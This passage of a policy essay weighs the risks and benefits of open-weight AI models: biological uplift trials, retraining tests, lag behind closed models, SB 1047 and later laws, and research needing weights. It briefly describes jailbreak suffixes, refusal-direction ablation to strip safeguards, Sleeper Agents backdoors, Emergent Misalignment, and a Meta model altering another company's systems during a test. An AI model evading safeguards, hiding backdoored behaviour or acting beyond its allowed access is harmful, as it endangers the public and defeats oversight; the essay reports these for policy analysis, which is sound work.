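Around the same time, the blogger 1a3orn checked the biological evidence behind a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn wrote that, apart from statements by Anthropic based on unpublished data, all of it rested on a single "experiment" without a control group. The hackathon also lacked a control group using an ordinary search engine, so the organisers could not show that either version of Llama 2 helped more than a search engine would have. Members of the hackathon team later accepted that their study did not show that existing open models increased the risk, but stood by their conclusion about future ones.

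Two trials in early 2024 did include control groups. The research organisation RAND had 36 people plan biological attacks in teams of three, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, all with web access and some with GPT-4 as well. It found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement, according to a comparison of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

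The models sometimes refused requests from RAND's participants, so the results may understate how much an open-weight model without safeguards could help. Both trials also used models that are now far out of date.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Results from 2025 were less reassuring. Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as a control group, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

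A good plan is of limited use to someone who cannot carry it out in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. The group with AI did better, but each group had only five people, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

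The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A co-author writing for METR (2026) said the result surprised many experts.

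With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

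Bad advice may also have held the AI group back. One task required choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, although many had also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had ended up using a combination of materials and a method that could work. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so the manual work may have been less of a barrier than it first appeared. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, which is a strong reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

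AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices up to 13 hours for the hardest of eight sets of problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those rounded figures imply a smaller ratio, and most of the assisted answers were still wrong. However, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so people who learned to use them better could gain more.

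Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. An open-weight model adds less risk when closed models are easy to misuse too.

The null results of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help with planning and analysis. The evidence about laboratory work is less clear. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts at tasks combining biology with programming, and one OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. If such robots become common, the need for manual skill will protect society less.

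None of these trials measured how many people would attempt an attack, which matters as much as the uplift. Suppose 20 people try each year and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% a year. That rises to about 2.8% if AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to about 5% if it makes each person 2.6 times as likely. If almost nobody tries, even a large uplift adds little danger. Someone who expects many attempts may reasonably worry about an effect too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

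### Safeguards that might survive release

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on the assumption that an attacker would retrain it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company rewarded one copy for succeeding at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. It trained another on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable computer systems. The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological danger. OpenAI concluded that the retrained model might slightly exceed other open-weight models in biology, but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do.

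This was a much harder test than checking whether the released version refuses bad requests, and few attackers could match OpenAI's skill or computing power. But a model that scores below o3 could still be useful to an attacker, because o3 was one of the models that helped Zhang's novices outperform experts. The test also covered only the training methods of 2025, and people can modify gpt-oss for as long as copies exist.

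Another approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models knew much less about that subject but did no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

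The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for instance through a search tool. The experiment also doesn't show whether a much larger model could work out the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data. Filtering will probably work better for biology than for computer security, because programmers need much the same skills to find a flaw whether they mean to fix it or exploit it. Casper nevertheless argues in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that developers can meaningfully reduce the risks.

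Filtering training data protects the public only if the developers of the strongest open models do it. Reflection AI removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text, but put off filtering for specific harms until future models. The Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

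### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed models available at the same time. *Beyond the Binary* reports a 2024 estimate of the lag by the research group Epoch AI, and AISI later gave a figure based on other groups' data. AISI has also run its own tests of models' cyber skills (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems).

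| Estimate | Abilities covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Various tasks | 5 to 22 |
| AISI, 2025 | General ability | 4 to 8 |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 |

For the July 2026 estimate, AISI gave models 70 short problems, some of which would normally require ten years' experience in computer security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thought would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. A full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did not get as far but cost only $1.19.

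AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warned that the lag might change. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber skills AISI had ever seen. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November.

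Kimi K3, the next leading open model, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, though it beat GLM-5.2, The Decoder reported. The results came from a joint British and American test, in which Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not refuse to help with the attacks.

The 2024 judgement that open models add little to the danger from tools that find software flaws therefore depends on what defenders do before open models catch up with closed ones. If they use the best closed models to find and fix flaws, an open model that arrives six months later will be less useful to criminals. Companies that are slow to install fixes will still be exposed.

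A short lag weakens arguments on both sides. Supporters of open weights can't rely on open models being far behind, since a model that trails by five months may have abilities that were new and alarming earlier the same year. Brooks notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed closed models, including GPT-5, released two days later. Brooks opposes keeping open models behind as a general practice, because everyone would then depend on a few companies for the best AI.

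Withholding one model may delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months, which is a problem for supporters of restriction. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that under an American ban on open weights, people could still download models from Chinese developers, who would face no American competition. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open models instead.

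The value of a few months also depends on the threat. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted when they compared AI with computer security. Developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes much longer. AISI measured only cyber skills, so its estimate does not show how long biologists would have to prepare.

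## What limits on open weights have safety advocates sought, and what became law?

Since 2023, AI safety advocates have proposed limits on open weights ranging from mandatory tests before release to prison sentences for publishing weights. Governments have adopted only the milder limits. By late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned developers from publishing weights, and the American officials who wanted restrictions worried mainly about China.

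### From testing to prohibition

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They acknowledged that open release speeds up research and spreads control over AI, but argued that some models would soon be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They said developers should test what a model can do after fine-tuning before deciding how to release it. A developer could then choose a staged release, or let researchers study the model without giving them the weights. They doubted that every developer would do this voluntarily and thought governments might need liability, licences or fines to enforce it.

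Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had long supported open-source software. In 2024 he wrote that releasing the weights of a sufficiently powerful system might do more harm than good, and that the decision should then be made democratically rather than by a chief executive.

By 2026, testing had support well beyond safety groups. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied wanting a ban but backed mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, domestic or foreign, must pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before anyone can sell it in the United States. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes tiers in which more capable models would face stricter conditions, and eventually only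 verified users might get some weights.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) illustrated its argument with two versions of one Meta model. During a security test, a contractor's mistake gave the closed Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason why publishing them should exempt the model from the same tests.

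Critics of this idea say that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replied that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. They can, but the developer of a closed model can still ban them. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy also accepted that testing has little effect unless the government bans the models that fail, so even this mild proposal can lead to bans.

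Under a liability rule, a developer could publish its weights but would have to pay if the model helped cause a disaster. California's SB 1047, the bill that came closest to putting the advocates' ideas into law, included such a rule.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a licensing system. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created a federal agency to issue permits for training and deploying the most powerful models. A company that relied on monitoring its users to keep a model safe would probably have struggled to get a permit to publish the weights. The blogger 1a3orn complained that several safety organisations had proposed thresholds low enough to outlaw open models already in use.

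The strongest proposals would prohibit publication. In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the US State Department, recommended that Congress urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for offenders. It also recommended a legal limit on the computing power used to train any model. The department said the report did not represent the government's views. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics shop.

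In September 2023, two months after Meta released Llama 2, Holly Elmore led a small protest outside the company's San Francisco office. The protesters wanted Meta to stop publishing its model weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation".

*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024, proposed that governments prohibit the development of superintelligence for twenty years and license powerful systems below that level. The prohibition would apply to building a superintelligence, whether or not anyone intended to publish it.

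### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the support of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other advocacy groups. The bill covered only very large models and aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could cause such harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable.

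Two clauses alarmed open-source developers. The first, quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, would have required "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The original definition of a shutdown included copies and modified versions of the model, and developers feared that this meant copies on strangers' computers, which they had no way to switch off. The second would have made the original developer responsible for "derivative" models, including versions fine-tuned by other people, even though a developer that published its weights could not see or prevent those changes.

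Wiener amended both clauses. By June, the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and anyone who fine-tuned a model using at least a quarter of the computing power originally used to train it would take over responsibility for the result. In August, he replaced that fraction with fixed amounts.

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, or about as capable as such models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million |
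| Shutdown | The model, its copies and modified versions | Only those the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning by someone else | Original developer responsible | Fine-tuner responsible above $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations; otherwise original developer |

The August amendments also dropped perjury charges for false safety statements and required companies to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" of safety. The state attorney general could still hold companies liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

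Suppose a company spent $150 million training a model and published the weights. A stranger then spent $50,000 removing the model's refusals, and a criminal used the altered copy to shut down a power grid. Under the final bill, the company would not have had to switch off the stranger's copy. But the copy would still have counted as a derivative of the company's model, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The company would therefore have needed to show that, before publishing the weights, it had taken reasonable care to keep such derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk.

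The amendments therefore removed an impossible duty, but the remaining duty of "reasonable care" was still demanding. It might have required developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data or test how much harm a fine-tuned copy could do. For a sufficiently dangerous model, it could have meant not publishing the weights at all. Supporters wanted that outcome, while opponents objected that no developer could predict what a court would consider reasonable.

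Opponents of the bill included Meta, OpenAI, Google, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in August that the bill would shackle open-source development, and she attacked its "kill switch". Wiener had already limited that clause to models under the developer's control, but her wider worry about liability still applied. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

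The bill would not have applied to the open models of the time. Meta reported that training its largest, Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. Meta was more likely thinking of its next models.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection applies equally to open and closed models, so the veto did not settle whether developers should answer for modified copies. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, responded that the bill had mostly asked companies to write, disclose and follow a safety policy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) called the veto a setback for responsible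 AI development around the world.

### What governments decided

In July 2024, two months before the veto, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report advising against restricting open weights. President Biden had ordered the report the previous year. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the marginal risk of open models, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the danger grew.

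In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open weights. The restrictions would have applied to a thief or foreign buyer of a closed model's weights, even though the developer could legally have posted the same weights online. The Trump administration told officials on 13 May 2025 not to enforce the rule, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

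In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged open-weight models. It called them valuable to business, research and America's position in the world, and left developers to choose between open and closed release.

The European Union gave open models lighter duties, within limits. Its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, normally requires developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

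The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public. Llama 3.1 was below California's proposed threshold but well above Europe's. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power originally used to train it generally takes on a developer's duties for the modification. This rule resembles Wiener's amendment of June 2024.

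Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations have to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who warn of such risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for what other people do with modified copies. A developer that wants to release a model's weights has to explain how it assessed the danger, but can then publish them.

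### Safety and rivalry with China

American officials started considering limits on Chinese open models in 2025, the year the Action Plan praised open weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked both plans. According to MeriTalk, members of both parties in Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI without special approval.

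In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of several agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the effort in July. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that the administration defended open-weight models while making the accusation. It objected to the alleged theft of American technology, an objection that would have applied equally if Moonshot had kept the weights private. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the administration to act to protect investment in American models. He added that Beijing was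 weighing its own export limits, and he suspected that it would not long tolerate the release of ever more powerful models with removable safeguards.

The White House then left open models out of its new system for reviewing powerful AI, which lets companies voluntarily submit closed models before release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

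Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made the fullest case against Chinese models on 20 November. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they had spent seven months investigating why companies used them, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that the companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

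The chairs compared this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE through American telephone networks. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026) warns that AI models will be harder to trace, because anyone can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. It also accuses Beijing of using cheap models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and points to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate terms.

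The comparison with Huawei is weak in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own computers even if China stops exporting new models. The company would lose future versions, and a licence might limit how it used the old one. But the permanence of released weights, which worries safety advocates, also gives customers some protection against being cut off.

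Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, listed several of the chairs' twelve recommendations. Congress or federal agencies would:

- start an American open-weight programme
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure
- create an "AI bill of materials", a record of the AI components in a product
- test Chinese models systematically.

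The chairs also raised dangers that safety advocates would recognise, including attacks on South Korean banks by someone who reportedly used a DeepSeek model. But their remedy depends on where a model comes from. If the danger is that criminals can remove a model's safeguards, an equally capable American open model would be just as dangerous, yet the chairs want the United States to build more of those. Just Security's proposal would treat Chinese and American models alike, so it is a better example of a safety-based policy. Flaws that a Chinese developer had deliberately hidden would be a security reason to treat Chinese models differently, though such flaws threaten companies using the model more than the victims of its misuse.

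### Could a government enforce a ban?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's closed models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer cannot switch off weights that people have already downloaded. For this reason, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* called an outright American ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce. The technology writer Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, argued that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files anyway.

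MacCarthy disagreed, arguing that most people get weights from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He thought a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not use them. He compared a ban to gun control and copyright law, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

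The size of the largest models supports part of his argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, and just holding them in memory would take eighteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Few criminals own that much hardware, so a rule for cloud companies would hinder many of them. It would do less against a foreign government or a criminal who rents computers abroad. It would do almost nothing against smaller models that run on a laptop, which people can share directly, as they did with LLaMA.

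A ban that some people evade would be more useful against fraud than against a pandemic virus. The damage from fraud depends on how many people commit it, so a law that stops most of them helps even if a few get through. But one determined group that keeps a copy of the model may be enough to cause a pandemic. Such a ban would also deprive law-abiding defenders of the model, an objection companies raised in a letter published by Microsoft (2026).

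Governments have more control over a model before its weights exist. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Z.ai had already missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. That month it released GLM-5.4 instead, built on an existing model, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. The delays may give defenders more time, but the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they publish their weights, and American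 developers can still train open models as before.

The Atlantic Council pointed out that federal agencies can also refuse particular AI products, or prefer American ones, without barring private companies from running public weights. Such purchasing rules are much easier to enforce than a general ban and protect the government's own systems, but they do nothing to stop an attacker.

MacCarthy concluded that the hardest problem was other countries' laws, and that the United States would need China's cooperation. He suggested making access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model, which would give Chinese companies a reason to comply. Both governments have an interest in stopping terrorists from getting dangerous models, but agreement would be harder if China regarded the tests as another way to hold back its companies.

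### Advocates who prefer another target

In 2015 Scott Alexander opposed OpenAI's plan to be open, but in 2026 he did not support a ban on open weights. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had once imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and turn anyone into a leading developer, but it turned out that people without enormous computing power could use an open model but not improve on it. He described himself as neutral and said most safety organisations had stayed quiet about the issue. That description fits their recent campaigns better than those of 2023 and 2024, when Elmore's protesters and several policy groups explicitly targeted open weights.

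Alexander's argument was mainly about political timing. He thought the public resists precautions against future dangers but overreacts after a small disaster. He concluded that advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning. A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it could win, so people have to prepare before they see any harm. Criminals with open models would probably cause limited damage first, and governments would then impose restrictions without the advocates' help. He expected the same of biological attacks, because AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly.

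He recognised that such attacks are so rare that AI might pass through the milder stage before anyone tried one. Another problem with his plan is that a ban imposed after a disaster could stop only later models. The model that caused it would remain available, so the plan works only if that model's worst effects are tolerable.

Other advocates want to stop the development of the strongest models, which are closed. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argued that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that build ever more capable successors. Current open models cannot do this, and their users lack the computing power to try. danielms therefore wanted governments to halt frontier development, and discussed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress. The author works for a company that serves open-weight models and so has a financial interest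 in keeping them free of limits, but the argument closely resembles ControlAI's. A halt would probably slow open models too, because some of their developers distill closed models.

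## What is the case that openness makes AI safer?

Many people who worry about AI believe that open models are safer than closed ones, contrary to the assumption behind proposals to limit open weights. In October 2023, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledged that criminals can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It called openness "an antidote, not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Aaron Gokaslan, who had published a copy of GPT-2 as a student.

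The signatories wanted more independent research, public scrutiny of AI systems, and easier entry for new developers, aims that require different amounts of openness. They admitted that they disagreed about how to release open models, so signing did not commit anyone to publishing the weights of the strongest models.

### Outside scrutiny

Supporters of open models often point to open-source software. In 2000, a committee that advised the US president on information technology considered whether such software was suitable for highly sensitive systems. It concluded that open code might be more secure, because anyone could search it for hidden trap doors and more programmers would find and fix bugs before attackers could use them. Wladawsky-Berger, the committee's industry co-chair, quoted this conclusion in *Are Open AI Models Safe?* (2023) and thinks the following decades proved it right.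 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made a similar point in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), where he wrote that security experts distrust any system that is safe only while its workings stay secret.

Research on open models has also exposed flaws in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues looked for strings of apparently meaningless text that would make a model comply with a harmful request. They used the weights of Vicuna, a model built on LLaMA, to calculate which changes to a string made a compliant answer more likely, and kept changing it until the model complied. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, even though the researchers had never seen those models' weights. The researchers warned the companies before publishing.

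OpenAI and Google could then block those strings for all their users at once, but nobody could do that for the copies of Vicuna that people had already downloaded. Software patches work largely because a flaw usually endangers the person running the program, who therefore wants the new version. Someone who uses a model to write scams has no such reason to update, and will keep the old copy if it refuses fewer requests.

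Scrutiny therefore helps most with flaws that hurt the model's own users. If a researcher finds that a hospital's open model misreads prescriptions, the hospital will want to replace it. Scrutiny helps much less with misuse, which is what most advocates of restriction fear.

Trap doors are also harder to find in weights than in source code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour, and nobody could have spotted it by reading the weights. Anthropic later found that simple measurements of the models' internal activity could reveal when they were about to misbehave. The models were built for the experiment, so the method may not catch a trap door that someone has tried to hide. But outsiders can take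 such measurements only if they have access to the model's internals.

### Research that needs the weights

EleutherAI, which dates its founding to July 2020, began mainly because of that need for access. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. Leahy had kept his copy of GPT-2 private a year earlier, and he later ran Conjecture under strict secrecy rules. The volunteers released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

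In a blog post defending this work, EleutherAI argued that the first AI powerful enough to transform society might just be a larger version of existing language models, so researchers should study such models before they became dangerous. Interpretability research requires access to a model's weights, and studying small models is not enough because some abilities appear only in large ones. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, which EleutherAI took as good evidence that models of that size could not end the world.

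EleutherAI also thought withholding models like GPT-3 was futile. It estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. It expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause over 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from well-funded actors. Several large companies soon built comparable models. But EleutherAI's own largest model appeared about twenty months after GPT-3 and had only about a ninth as many parameters, so volunteers could not easily match a leading laboratory. A terrorist group may also be very dangerous without being rich, and would gain a great deal from a model it could never have trained.

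The case about research has held up better. Several well-known studies depended on open weights:

- Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced where GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J stored particular facts, then changed those facts by editing the weights.
- Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined thirteen open chat models. In each, they found one pattern of internal activity that controlled refusals. Erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

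The second study helped explain why safety training is so fragile, but hobbyists soon used its method to stop other open models from refusing requests.

Supervised access might have been enough, since a company could in principle have run either team's code on its own computers and returned only the results. For some questions, an ordinary commercial service is sufficient. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The team did not need GPT-4o's weights to discover this, though they also found a similar, weaker effect in an open model.

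Supervised access has mostly failed for practical reasons. OpenAI refused the Grover team the access it wanted to GPT-2, and later admitted few of the academics who applied to study GPT-3. With supervised access, Arditi's team would have needed permission from several competing companies in the United States and China, some of which might not have welcomed a study of how to disable their safeguards. Companies also retire old models, and then nobody can repeat experiments on them. A neutral body that granted access could solve some of these problems, but only if companies had to cooperate with it.

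Researchers may also need the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. The Allen Institute for AI's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) argues that people who see only a closed model's answers can never learn what information it contains or how it uses its data.

EleutherAI limited its own argument by saying it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", because no one could know what such a system might do. The need for research is therefore a good reason to publish less capable models, whose dangers people already understand fairly well, but a weaker reason to publish the strongest. If the worst behaviour appears only in the strongest models, researchers will most need access to them when publication is most dangerous, and supervised access will be the safer way to provide it.

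### Power in a few hands

LeCun's main objection to closed AI was political. Wladawsky-Berger quotes him as calling the growing secrecy of Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake", because consumers and governments would reject AI controlled by a couple of powerful American companies. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who both came to favour limits on open weights.

Howard gave the fullest version of this argument. He was answering a 2023 policy paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most powerful models. His reasoning ran as follows:

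1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will do no harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is useless for sending a blackmail threat.
2. A regulator that demands such a guarantee will have to keep the full model from the public and let people use only a restricted service.
3. Those with the full model can fine-tune it, study it and use it to build a better one, so their lead will grow.
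4. Everyone else who wants money or power will then try to get a full model. Large companies and governments can spend $100 million or so to train one, and criminals can steal a copy.
5. The rich and the ruthless will end up with the strongest AI, and honest people without money will have no equal means of defence.

Howard could therefore hold both that weights are easy to steal and that closing them concentrates power, since stolen weights go to people who are willing to steal. He also warned that a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, and that ambitious people would try to control it. He preferred to regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers.

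Two of Howard's premises are weaker now than when he wrote. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, so a model that can act on its own may do harm while its developer is still checking it. He also wrote "We have time", and cited a forecast of less than a 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which looks far too low after the advances of 2026.

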